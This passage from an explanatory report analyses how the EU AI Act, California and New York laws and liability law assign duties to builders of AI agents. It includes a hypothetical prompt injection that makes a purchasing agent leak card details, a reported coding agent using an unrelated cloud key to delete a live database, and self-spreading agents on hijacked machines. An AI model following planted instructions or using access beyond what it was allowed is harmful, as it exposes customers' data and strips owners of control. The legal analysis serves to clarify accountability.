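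For now, the models that are easiest to copy are not the most capable ones. Hardware also limits where they can run. Most hijacked home computers and office servers have no graphics card that can hold a useful model, so an agent that spread to ten thousand of them might be able to run its model on only a few hundred. The other machines could still send requests to hijacked models elsewhere, as the agent that Symantec caught was trying to do. The agent would then not need to carry any weights, but it would lose access to each model as soon as the owner noticed the bill.

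## Do laws on frontier models reach the people who build agents?

Lawmakers wrote most of the new law on advanced AI for the companies that train the models. California's and New York's laws cover only those companies, so a builder who trains nothing has no duties under them. The European Union's AI Act also covers people who build AI systems on someone else's model or put such systems to work. Their duties depend mainly on what the system is for.

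### Three roles in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages until August 2028. It covers companies outside the EU if they sell there or if people in the EU use what their systems produce. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines how the Act applies to agents, starting with the three roles it divides responsibility among.

The provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as OpenAI or Alibaba, develops a model that can do a wide range of tasks and puts it on the EU market. The provider of an AI system develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name, even for free. Most builders who offer their agents to others have this role. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. One company can have several roles. For example, Anthropic is both a model provider and a system provider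 when it sells Claude Code.

An agent nearly always counts as an AI system. Gardhouse and colleagues quote the Commission's advice that an agent contains at least a general-purpose model and usually has an interface, which is enough to make it a system.

The start-up that sells customer-support agents is the system provider, the developer whose API it uses is the model provider, and each online shop is a deployer, even if the shop's owner has never seen the agent's instructions. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), a law firm's reading of the transparency guidelines that the Commission published in November, explains that a deployer is whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used, even without technical control. A firm that hires an advertising agency and has no say in whether the agency uses AI is not a deployer.

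A hobbyist who runs an agent at home is not a deployer, because the legal definition excludes personal, non-professional use (*Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, Springlex's copy of the legal text).

For most agents the resulting duties are light. People must be told that they are dealing with an AI, which Anthropic's usage policy already required of the start-up and which EU law has required since August 2026. Providers and deployers must take steps to improve their staff's understanding of AI. A few practices are banned for everyone, such as social scoring and, with some exceptions, reading workers' emotions. Jones Walker notes that fraudsters and impersonators are the people least likely to follow the disclosure rule.

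### The high-risk gateway

The heavy duties in the EU AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices or lifts, that need an outside safety assessment, or is itself such a product. It is also high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing, migration, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. There are some exceptions to the Annex III rule for systems that play only a minor part in a decision.

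The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks throughout its life, keep detailed technical documentation, make human oversight possible and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Whether the heavy duties apply therefore depends largely on the "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This works well for a program that only scores loan applications, but badly for an agent that can do almost any office task, because the agent's provider could avoid the heavy duties by never mentioning a listed use.

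The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) would close much of this gap. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose, particularly when they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's other material promotes it.

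Suppose a company sells a general office agent. Its terms forbid using the agent for hiring, but a video on its website shows the agent ranking job applicants. Under the draft, the agent is high-risk. If the company removes the video and clearly excludes hiring in all its materials, the agent is not high-risk, even though some customers may still use it to rank applicants.

Lawyers and researchers emphasize different parts of this test. *AI Agents Under EU Law*, written a month before the draft, advises agent providers to ask which uses are reasonably foreseeable. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) stresses that foreseeable misuse does not by itself become part of the intended purpose. Both can be right, because a foreseeable use counts against a provider who did not exclude it, but counts as misuse if the provider properly excluded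 it.

The Commission would also classify linked systems together, so an agent that gathers data for a program that makes hiring decisions would share that program's classification. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), which introduces a safety test for agents, concludes that this could make all general-purpose models high-risk. That seems to go too far, because the high-risk rules apply to systems, and a model becomes part of a system only when somebody builds it into one. The paper is more convincing on its example of an employee who uses a general-purpose agent to filter job applications. That high-risk system must have a provider, and the paper argues that the duties fall on the company that supplied the agent. Under the draft, this would be correct unless the company had consistently excluded its use in hiring.

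The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission promised a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a post by Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software.

Even a perfect test of intended purpose would miss many of the agents that have caused trouble so far, because Annex III lists systems by field of use, regardless of their permissions. A program that only ranks CVs is high-risk, but a personal assistant that can read every email, run any command and spend its owner's money is not.

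### When a builder takes over the provider's duties

A deployer can become a provider without meaning to. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* (the text in force since July 2026), this happens when someone puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

The insurer's agent is a good test of the last of these. It now copies scanned claims into a database, which is not a listed use. If an employee rewrote its instructions so that it also read health insurance applications and suggested premiums, that would be a listed use. Who became responsible would then depend on what the hosted platform's provider has written about its product.

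Under the Commission's draft, the platform was already a high-risk system if its materials did not consistently exclude insurance pricing. In that case, the platform company is the provider and has the main duties, while the insurer remains a deployer. If the materials did consistently exclude it, the insurer has changed the purpose and becomes the provider of that particular system in place of the platform company.

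The 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, give more detail on the original provider's duties to the new provider. The original provider must hand over adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give targeted access for testing. It has none of these duties if it has clearly stated that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one.

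A careful platform company can therefore exclude high-risk uses and avoid both the duties and the obligation to help. The insurer would then have to document and test an agent whose loop, tools and model belong to other companies. An employee with no programming experience could put the insurer in that position by editing a text box. The rule still has some logic, because the insurer ignored a clear instruction. The rule would work better if the platform also blocked the excluded use, but the exemption doesn't require this.

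The provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its model, tools or other components must also agree in writing on what information and help the suppliers will give. People who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, so volunteers who maintain a framework don't have to sign agreements with every company that uses it. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models, even those with public weights.

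In June, the Brussels think tank CERRE reported in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that the Commission's AI Office was still writing guidelines on how responsibility passes along the chain and on what counts as a substantial modification. Builders who replace the model in their agent every few months particularly need the guidance on substantial modification.

### Changing the model

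A builder who trains an existing model further could become a model provider. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this depends on whether the change makes a significant difference to the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", as quoted in a PYMNTS report. The Commission's rough measure is computing power, counted in floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer does in training. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the further training has to use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

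Few builders will come close. The Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose only if its training used more than 10^23 operations, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, so the lowest possible limit for someone who modifies one is about a third of that. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token. Suppose a builder trains a 27-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each:

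```
tokens            = 10,000 × 1,000                 = 10 million
operations used   = 6 × 27 billion × 10 million    ≈ 1.6 × 10^18
lowest limit      = 10^23 / 3                      ≈ 3.3 × 10^22

limit / operations used                            ≈ 20,000
```

The builder would need about 20,000 times as much training to reach even the lowest limit, and the limit would be higher for a larger original model. If the builder can't find out how much computing power the original took, the Commission sets the limit at a third of 10^23, or a third of 10^25 for the most capable models.

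This rule spares ordinary builders paperwork that would make no sense for them. But training a model to stop refusing harmful requests also takes little computing power, so someone can change a model's risk a great deal and stay below the limit. The Commission calls the limit "indicative", so it could in principle apply the wider test instead, though its guidelines give builders little reason to expect that.

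A modifier who exceeds the limit usually has to document only the changes, including the data used. But if the original is one of the most capable models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties of that class, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

A builder can also become a model provider without training anything. The European Commission (2025) describes a developer that supplies a model to a builder outside the EU and clearly rules out its use in the EU. If the builder puts the model in an agent and sells the agent in the EU anyway, the builder counts as the model's provider. An American start-up that sold such an agent in France would have to describe how the model was trained, which only the developer knows.

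### The open-source exemptions

The EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules. An open-source agent such as OpenClaw can therefore stay outside the high-risk rules, however much access its users give it.

Developers of open models have a narrower exemption. They don't have to write the technical documentation that other developers prepare for regulators and builders, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. A builder who downloads a model may therefore receive less information about it than one who pays for an API.

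The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The Commission presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that point or learning that it will. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than one would expect from that much training, but it can't avoid the classification by pointing to its safeguards. That seems wise for open-weight models, since anyone can train the safeguards away.

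Uploading weights to a public site for download in the EU counts as putting the model on the market, and the Commission treats the developer as the provider, not the site that hosts the files. These rules apply to a Chinese developer as much as to a French one. Enforcing them against a company with no staff or assets in Europe would be harder, and fines would not remove the copies that builders already have.

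### What developers must do about other people's agents

Under the EU AI Act, the companies that train the most capable models have to assess and reduce systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign, explains how. The Act lets developers use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but it reserves the legal presumption of compliance for formal European standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, an October 2026 briefing, also says that only these standards give the presumption, and that the Commission had not yet requested any for models. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the Code gives a company the presumption, but the briefing's reading is closer to the Act.

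Much of the Code concerns what a model might do in somebody else's agent. Every signatory must assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of human control, offensive hacking, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for other risks that follow from the model's abilities, including collusion between AI systems.

Testing must bring out the model's full capabilities, including those it has with tools and a scaffold. The developer has to let the model work towards a goal over many steps, not just answer questions in a chat. Outside evaluators take part, and the developer must keep collecting information after release, such as incident reports.

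The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a margin for errors in its tests and for later improvements in the model's abilities. If the risk is too high, it has to restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The safeguards can include limiting who gets access and releasing the model gradually.

These requirements come close to addressing the dangers that outside builders add. They are also the law's main response to agents used for crime, since Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Code covers malicious misuse much more thoroughly than the Act itself, which gives it little attention.

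Still, a developer can test only some of the scaffolds that builders will write, and OpenAI's results suggest that a model can behave very differently from one scaffold to another. Realistic tests are also dangerous, as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed.

### When each duty applies

The omnibus law postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the dates in the table, which match those in the Parliament's briefing.

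| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure that people are dealing with an AI; Commission can fine model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-generated intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
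| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The Act's duties for those who train models therefore took effect first, more than two years before the heavy duties for those who build systems. Until December 2027, the builder of an agent that ranks job applicants has no duties under the Act's high-risk rules, though data protection and discrimination law already apply.

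Some agents may stay outside the high-risk rules even after that. A system already in use before its start date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities are treated more strictly. A hiring agent put on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt if its design doesn't change significantly. However, few agents stay the same for long, and a builder who changes the model or adds tools may lose this exemption.

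### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers". These are companies or people who have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Later fine-tuning counts towards that total, but someone who fine-tunes another company's model becomes a frontier developer only if they use, or plan to use, that much computing power themselves.

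All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliated companies, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's approach, including the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Its deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, which is shorter than California's.

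| Rules | Training compute, in operations | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | More than 10^23, as a guide | No threshold |
| EU, model with systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 | No threshold |
| California SB 53, all frontier developers | More than 10^26 | No threshold |
| California SB 53, large frontier developers | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act, main duties | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million |

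A builder who only calls a model over an API has used none of this computing power, so they could have a billion dollars in revenue and millions of customers and still be outside both state laws. High revenue adds duties only for companies that have passed the computing threshold.

California's legislators had agents in mind when they wrote SB 53, whose catastrophic risks include a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and one that escapes the control of its developer or user. But if this happened in an outsider's agent, the outsider would have no duty to report it, though any member of the public can send a report to the state. The model's developer has to report incidents it knows about, but it might not learn of one involving an agent that ran on downloaded weights.

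In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft a federal law that would override them. The order can't override state laws itself, since that takes Congress or a court. The outcome of this dispute matters less to most agent builders than to OpenAI or Google, because neither of these two state laws gives most builders duties that a federal law could remove.

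### The four builders under both systems

| Builder | Role under the EU AI Act | EU duties | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist with a local agent | Not a deployer while the use is personal | Almost none | None |
| Start-up on a developer's API | System provider, with each shop as a deployer | Make clear to shoppers that they are dealing with an AI; support staff understanding of AI | None |
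| Company on a hosted platform (the insurer) | Deployer, but becomes the provider if it adopts a listed use that the platform excluded | Support staff understanding of AI; high-risk duties from December 2027 if the agent prices health or life insurance | None |
| Criminal with an open-source framework | Probably a deployer | The bans and disclosure rules, which a criminal will ignore | None |

None of the four has to meet high-risk requirements for what their agent does now. The insurer is closest, because its business includes risk assessment and pricing, which are on the high-risk list. Deciding claims would not obviously count as either.

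The criminal already breaks older laws against hacking and fraud, so another legal duty would add little. The AI Act affects this agent mainly through the model inside it. If the model's developer falls under the systemic-risk rules and has properly assessed its hacking ability, the criminal may get a model with better safeguards or have to wait longer for the model. A criminal who retrains the model to remove its refusals is still far below the threshold for becoming its provider.

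### Who should have the duties?

There is a good case for regulating mainly the companies that train models. They are few, they have the money and expertise to run difficult tests, and computing power is easier to measure than the danger of a particular agent. Gardhouse and colleagues accept part of this case, arguing that some risks, such as a model reproducing sensitive training data, are best handled in the model because otherwise every builder would have to create the same safeguard.

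It also protects small builders. The hobbyist could not write a risk-management file, and a start-up might give up if it had to write one for a parcel-tracking agent. Requiring these files would probably favour large companies, which can afford lawyers, without making parcel tracking any safer.

The case against is that some risks don't exist until somebody assembles the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a model developer can't fully foresee what will happen with a particular set of tools in a particular workplace. Their main example is an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop. In the first trial, it sold metal cubes at a loss and claimed it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but when the same system ran a shop at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000, gave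 away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

The example is useful because the model and the scaffold stayed the same while the people around the agent changed. The model developer's tests did not predict the result, even with the right scaffold. But the losses were small, and a shop that journalists were trying to trick is not typical of how companies use agents.

Gardhouse and colleagues are also doubtful about the rules for builders who do fall under the high-risk category. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which is easy to define for a program that sorts images. They ask what accuracy would mean for an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where officials must balance efficiency, fairness and local policy and no single answer is correct. Agents, they argue, strain the Act's assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks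 stay fairly stable and that each person's role is clear.

The two positions fit different harms. Rules for developers make most sense for the most dangerous abilities, such as finding unknown flaws in software, because those abilities come largely from training and a builder can do little about them. Rules for builders make more sense for accidents caused by careless permissions, which the model developer doesn't choose. Current laws leave a gap in dealing with these accidents, because the AI Act's high-risk duties don't depend on how much an agent can access. Under either set of rules, liability law would still have to settle who pays when an agent harms someone.

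The omnibus law's new ban on intimate images made without consent takes a different approach that could work for agents. The ban applies to providers if their system is meant to make such images, or if it can foreseeably make them without significant technical changes and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for that purpose. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), what counts as a reasonable correction after people find a way around the safeguards depends partly on how the provider released the system, including whether it was open-source. A similar rule for agents could require whoever publishes one to take reasonable steps against a foreseeable harm, whether or not the agent's field is on a list. It would be harder to write, because an agent with too much access is much harder to define than a forbidden image.

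Any rule for builders would also need enforcement. Under the Act, national authorities supervise most AI systems, while the AI Office in Brussels supervises general-purpose models. When an agent fails, it may be unclear whether the fault lies in the model or in what the builder added, and therefore which authority should investigate. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this uncertainty could delay action, and that governments already struggle to find the money and technical staff for the work.

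## Who answers for harm done by an agent built on someone else's model?

When regulation fails to prevent harm, liability law decides who pays. A person harmed by an outsider's agent can have six possible defendants: the model developer, the author of the framework, the supplier of a tool, the builder, the deployer and the user who gave the agent its task. According to legal experts in The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*, courts have largely yet to deal with harm done by agents, so most answers must come from older law.

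### One leak and six possible defendants

Suppose a start-up sells a purchasing agent to small businesses. It rents the model through an API, uses a free framework maintained by volunteers, and adds another company's web-browsing tool. A caterer in Dublin signs up and connects the agent to its bookings file so that deliveries go to the right address. An employee asks the agent to find 200 wine glasses for a wedding. One of the web pages it opens contains hidden instructions for any AI that reads it to send its files to a certain address for a "stock check", and the agent sends the bookings file. The file contains the wedding client's home address and card details, and a thief spends €900 before the client notices.

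Whoever wrote the hidden text is the main culprit, but the client will probably never find them. To choose among the other six, one can ask who could have prevented the leak, who knew of the risk and who can pay.

| Party | Could they have prevented the leak? | Did they know of the risk? | Can they pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Partly, by training the model to resist hidden instructions | Yes in general, but not about the bookings file | Yes |
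| Framework's author | Partly, by making approval the default | Probably | Rarely |
| Tool provider | Partly, by stripping hidden text from pages | Probably | Varies |
| Builder (the start-up) | Yes, by keeping private files away from an agent that reads unknown pages | It should have known | Perhaps not |
| Deployer (the caterer) | Partly, by keeping card details out of the file | Probably not | Perhaps, through business insurance |
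| User (the employee) | Hardly | Probably not | Rarely |

Holding the start-up responsible is the best way to prevent harm, while holding the developer responsible is the best way to make sure victims are paid. Neither company can judge alone how likely a leak is, because the developer knows roughly how often its model follows hidden instructions and the start-up knows which files the agent can open.

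This is a case of the many-hands problem, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied to computing in the 1990s. Gardhouse and colleagues describe it as a situation where responsibility, control and knowledge are so fragmented that no participant has a complete view of the risk. They consider tool suppliers the hardest case, because these companies often fall outside the main roles in the EU's AI Act, and their contracts may be all that obliges them to share information.

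Something similar happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had a problem with a password or key while working in a test environment. It found a key to the company's cloud account in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live customer database. Brinsa is a commentator writing on his own site, so the details need some caution. On his account, Anthropic supplied the model, Cursor supplied the scaffold, PocketOS left a powerful key within reach and the cloud company accepted the command, so each could blame the other three.

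### Suing for carelessness

The wedding client's most obvious claim is negligence. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told a Washington discussion that such a claim generally requires that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused an injury the law recognises (Keith, 2026, *Panel*).

The client has a fair case against the start-up. OpenAI warned builders about instructions hidden in untrusted text as early as 2023, but the start-up still let one agent read unknown pages, open private files and send data out. The case against the developer is weaker, because the model was easy to trick but the start-up's decisions allowed the trick to cause a leak. The volunteers have an even better defence, since they gave away general-purpose code and had no dealings with the caterer.

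But negligence depends on what a reasonable builder would have done, and agents are too new for a settled standard. The lawyer Hawthorne raises a deeper difficulty in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*. If reasonable care can't remove the risk that agents will harm third parties, negligence may be the wrong framework, because a start-up that took such care would owe nothing and the client would bear the loss.

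In Dublin the client has another option. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to compensation from an organisation that breaks its rules on personal data. The caterer decides why it keeps the client's details, so it answers for them first. Once a breach of the rules is established, the caterer escapes liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible for the harm. The start-up, which handles the data on the caterer's behalf, can be liable too. This is probably the client's best route after a leak, although it leads first to the caterer, which understood the agent least.

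### Blaming the software

In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal. A company is often bound by what its agents agree to. Under a rule called vicarious liability, an employer also usually has to pay for harm that employees do in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

Neither rule fits an AI agent neatly, because the software isn't a person. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on technology and English law, concluded that an AI can't owe duties or incur liability, so nobody can be vicariously liable for it. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* adds that an employer may still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI negligently. So under English law the caterer could be liable if its employee gave the agent a careless instruction, but not simply because the agent misbehaved.

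The same reasoning stops a company from blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a man booking flights after his grandmother's death that he could apply for the bereavement discount later. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had told him, in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found the airline negligent and awarded him about C$650 in damages.

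The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. Still, the decision is a useful precedent for victims, because the customer could hold the company that deployed the chatbot responsible without knowing who had trained the model or written the software.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by claiming that it acted autonomously. The law covers outside builders as well as model developers. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it, and a builder and a developer would use those arguments to blame each other.

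A pending case may show how useful the statute is. In autumn 2026 a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. It argues that OpenAI's agents violated California's computer-access law, and that the company made this more likely by switching off safeguards and continuing its tests after warning signs. The Indian Express lists other actions from the same week, including one in which Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by an outside group. All of these concern agents that a developer ran itself. OpenAI was the model developer, builder and deployer, so even a clear ruling against it would not settle how to divide responsibility among separate companies.

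### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important ruling so far on an agent acting on someone else's website is *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. It sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents off the site, and in November 2025 it sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In March 2026 a lower court ordered Perplexity to stop, but the Ninth Circuit cancelled that order in August. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the ruling survived a further challenge in September.

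The case depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The judges took the word to mean entering a computer system, and they concluded that the user does this. Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's, and the law applies to persons, whereas the judges considered the assistant a tool. They added that Amazon's reading might turn ordinary shoppers into accomplices to a federal crime.

This protects builders whose agents work through the user's own browser, but it makes the user more likely to be held responsible. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service, which bind its customers. A shopper whose agent ignores those terms may be the one who broke the contract.

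The ruling could also leave a gap. Suppose a user asks for wine glasses and the agent gets into a supplier's private database on its own initiative. The hacking law requires intent, and the user didn't intend the break-in. The builder may have been careless but, on the judges' reasoning, didn't enter the database. The supplier would probably have to rely on negligence instead, and the judges said they weren't deciding claims in tort, the branch of law that includes negligence. They also limited their ruling to the facts before them and left open whether a company with more control over its agent might count as entering.

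### Software as a product

Under product liability, a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985 and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory part of the law, make clear that this includes software that runs in the cloud and that companies providing AI systems count as manufacturers.

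Under the directive, the start-up is the manufacturer of the purchasing agent. It also covers makers of defective components, including digital services the product can't work without, so the model developer could be liable alongside the start-up. The developer has a defence if the fault lies in the design of the finished product, and it would surely argue that giving the agent the bookings file was such a fault. The start-up couldn't reduce its liability by blaming the person who planted the hidden text, because a third party's act doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim.

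The rules on proof help most with the many-hands problem. A victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the defendant disclose evidence, which for an agent would include its logs. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. Where several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any one of them, and the companies then settle among themselves how much each should pay.

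However, the wedding client can't use any of this. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of private data. Under its recitals, a privacy infringement or a purely financial loss isn't enough by itself. If a commercial agent on the client's own computer had deleted the wedding photographs, the client could have claimed the cost of recovering them. Many of the harms agents have caused so far, such as stolen records and unwanted accounts, are more like the leak than the deletion of photographs.

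The volunteers who wrote the framework are also exempt, because the directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Publishing code on an open repository doesn't normally count as commercial, and neither does most free software from non-profits. But a company that puts such code into a commercial product is liable for the code's defects, so the start-up is responsible for bugs in the framework. This seems sensible, because volunteers who faced claims from every company using their code would probably stop publishing it.

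It is less clear whether the exemption applies when a large company gives away model weights, because it depends on whether the supply is commercial, and a product can be commercial even if it is free. A developer that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid cloud service might fall outside the exemption, while a university that published the same weights would probably be exempt. Courts would also have to decide how far the developer answers for a model that others have retrained. Speakers on the Washington panel listed modification by several parties among the situations where liability is hard to establish.

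Victims usually can't enforce the directive against a private company until their country has adopted it into national law, and countries have been slow to do so. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found in June 2026 that only Hungary had passed its law and ten other countries had published drafts. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had promised to meet the 9 December deadline but had not published a draft.

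Britain's strict liability rules still typically cover AI only when it is part of a physical product. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) describes a proposal by the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, to extend the rules to software and AI. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, according to the Law Commission's *product liability* page, and any change would need legislation.

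### The law that Europe dropped

The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped victims like the wedding client. It covered fault-based claims, including for losses that product liability excludes. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. The European Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, during a wider retreat from regulation. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) describes the result as a shift from liability reform to rules that companies must follow in advance, with liability left largely to national law.

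The withdrawal has limited effect on agents because the disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems, and an agent that buys wine glasses isn't one. The result is still odd, because a person whose photographs an agent deletes gets help with the evidence, while a person whose card details it leaks has to rely on data protection law or prove fault with whatever help national courts offer.

### Passing the bill down the chain

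Companies also divide responsibility by contract. Anthropic's usage policy makes builders responsible for what their agents do, and other terms go further. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Dickinson Wright, describes updated commercial terms from an unnamed major AI provider that make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

In the example, the start-up accepts terms like these from the developer. It then writes similar ones for the caterer, perhaps capping its liability at the price of a year's subscription. Each company passes the risk on until it reaches the caterer, which had no say in the terms and couldn't have inspected the agent.

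These contracts don't bind the wedding client, who signed none of them. The European Union's directive also stops manufacturers from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person. But contracts still largely determine who bears the cost in the end. If the client wins €900 from the caterer, and the start-up's terms cap its liability at €300, the caterer loses at least €600 even if the start-up's design caused the leak.

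There are good reasons to allow this between businesses. A developer that charges a fraction of a cent per request can't insure every use of its model, and a builder knows more about its own product. A large customer can also negotiate better terms. The argument is much weaker for the caterer, which could only accept or reject the developer's standard terms.

### Who should pay?

Lawyers have proposed several ways to make liability more predictable. In 2020, Anat Lior argued that whoever puts an AI to work should be liable for the harm it does without proof of fault, by analogy with an employer's responsibility for staff. Suppose an agent saves a shop €2,000 a year but, even with reasonable care, causes €3,000 of harm to other people. The shop owes nothing under negligence, so it keeps using the agent. If strict liability makes it pay the €3,000, it has a reason to stop or find a safer agent.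 The victim also knows whom to sue under strict liability.

The objection to holding the shop strictly liable is that it often has the least control. It would pay for harm caused by a flaw in a model it can't examine, and the builder and the developer would have less reason to fix the flaw unless the shop could recover the money from them. Strict liability for deployers therefore works best with limits on contracts that shift that cost onto them.

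Others want model developers, which can pay and can fix a flaw for many builders at once, to bear more of the duty. According to Dickinson Wright, the proposed US AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, would extend civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents to both the companies that build the agents and the businesses that run them. Speakers on the panel that Keith reports on warned against assuming that a developer has criminal intent just because its agent broke the law.

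A developer that had to pay for anything an outsider's agent did might sell only to large companies that it could inspect, and stop publishing weights. That would reduce some risks but also shut out start-ups. It seems more reasonable to hold the developer responsible only for what it can control, which means testing how easily its model follows hidden instructions, telling builders the results and correcting known flaws.

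A third proposal is to give agents a legal identity. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested studying a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, which would make the robots themselves responsible for repairing any damage they caused. Victims would have a single defendant, but it would have no money unless someone were required to provide it, and owners could use it to shield themselves. It is also unclear what would count as the defendant when a thousand copies of one model run under different instructions. Arbel and colleagues' *How to Count AIs* discusses this problem of telling agents apart. An identifier that leads back to a responsible person avoids most of these difficulties without making the software a legal person.

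Compulsory insurance would more directly address who can pay. The Washington panel discussed a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law under which nuclear plant operators carry private insurance and share the cost of a large accident. Insurers could also demand precautions, such as a cap on spending or a separate account for the agent, before covering a start-up.

But nuclear plants are few and licensed, while nobody knows how many people build agents. Insurers also rely on losses being mostly independent, which they aren't when many agents share a model, and they have little loss history to set prices from. Insurance seems practical for companies that sell agents to others, since their customers can insist on it, but much less so for hobbyists.

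### Builders who can't pay or can't be found

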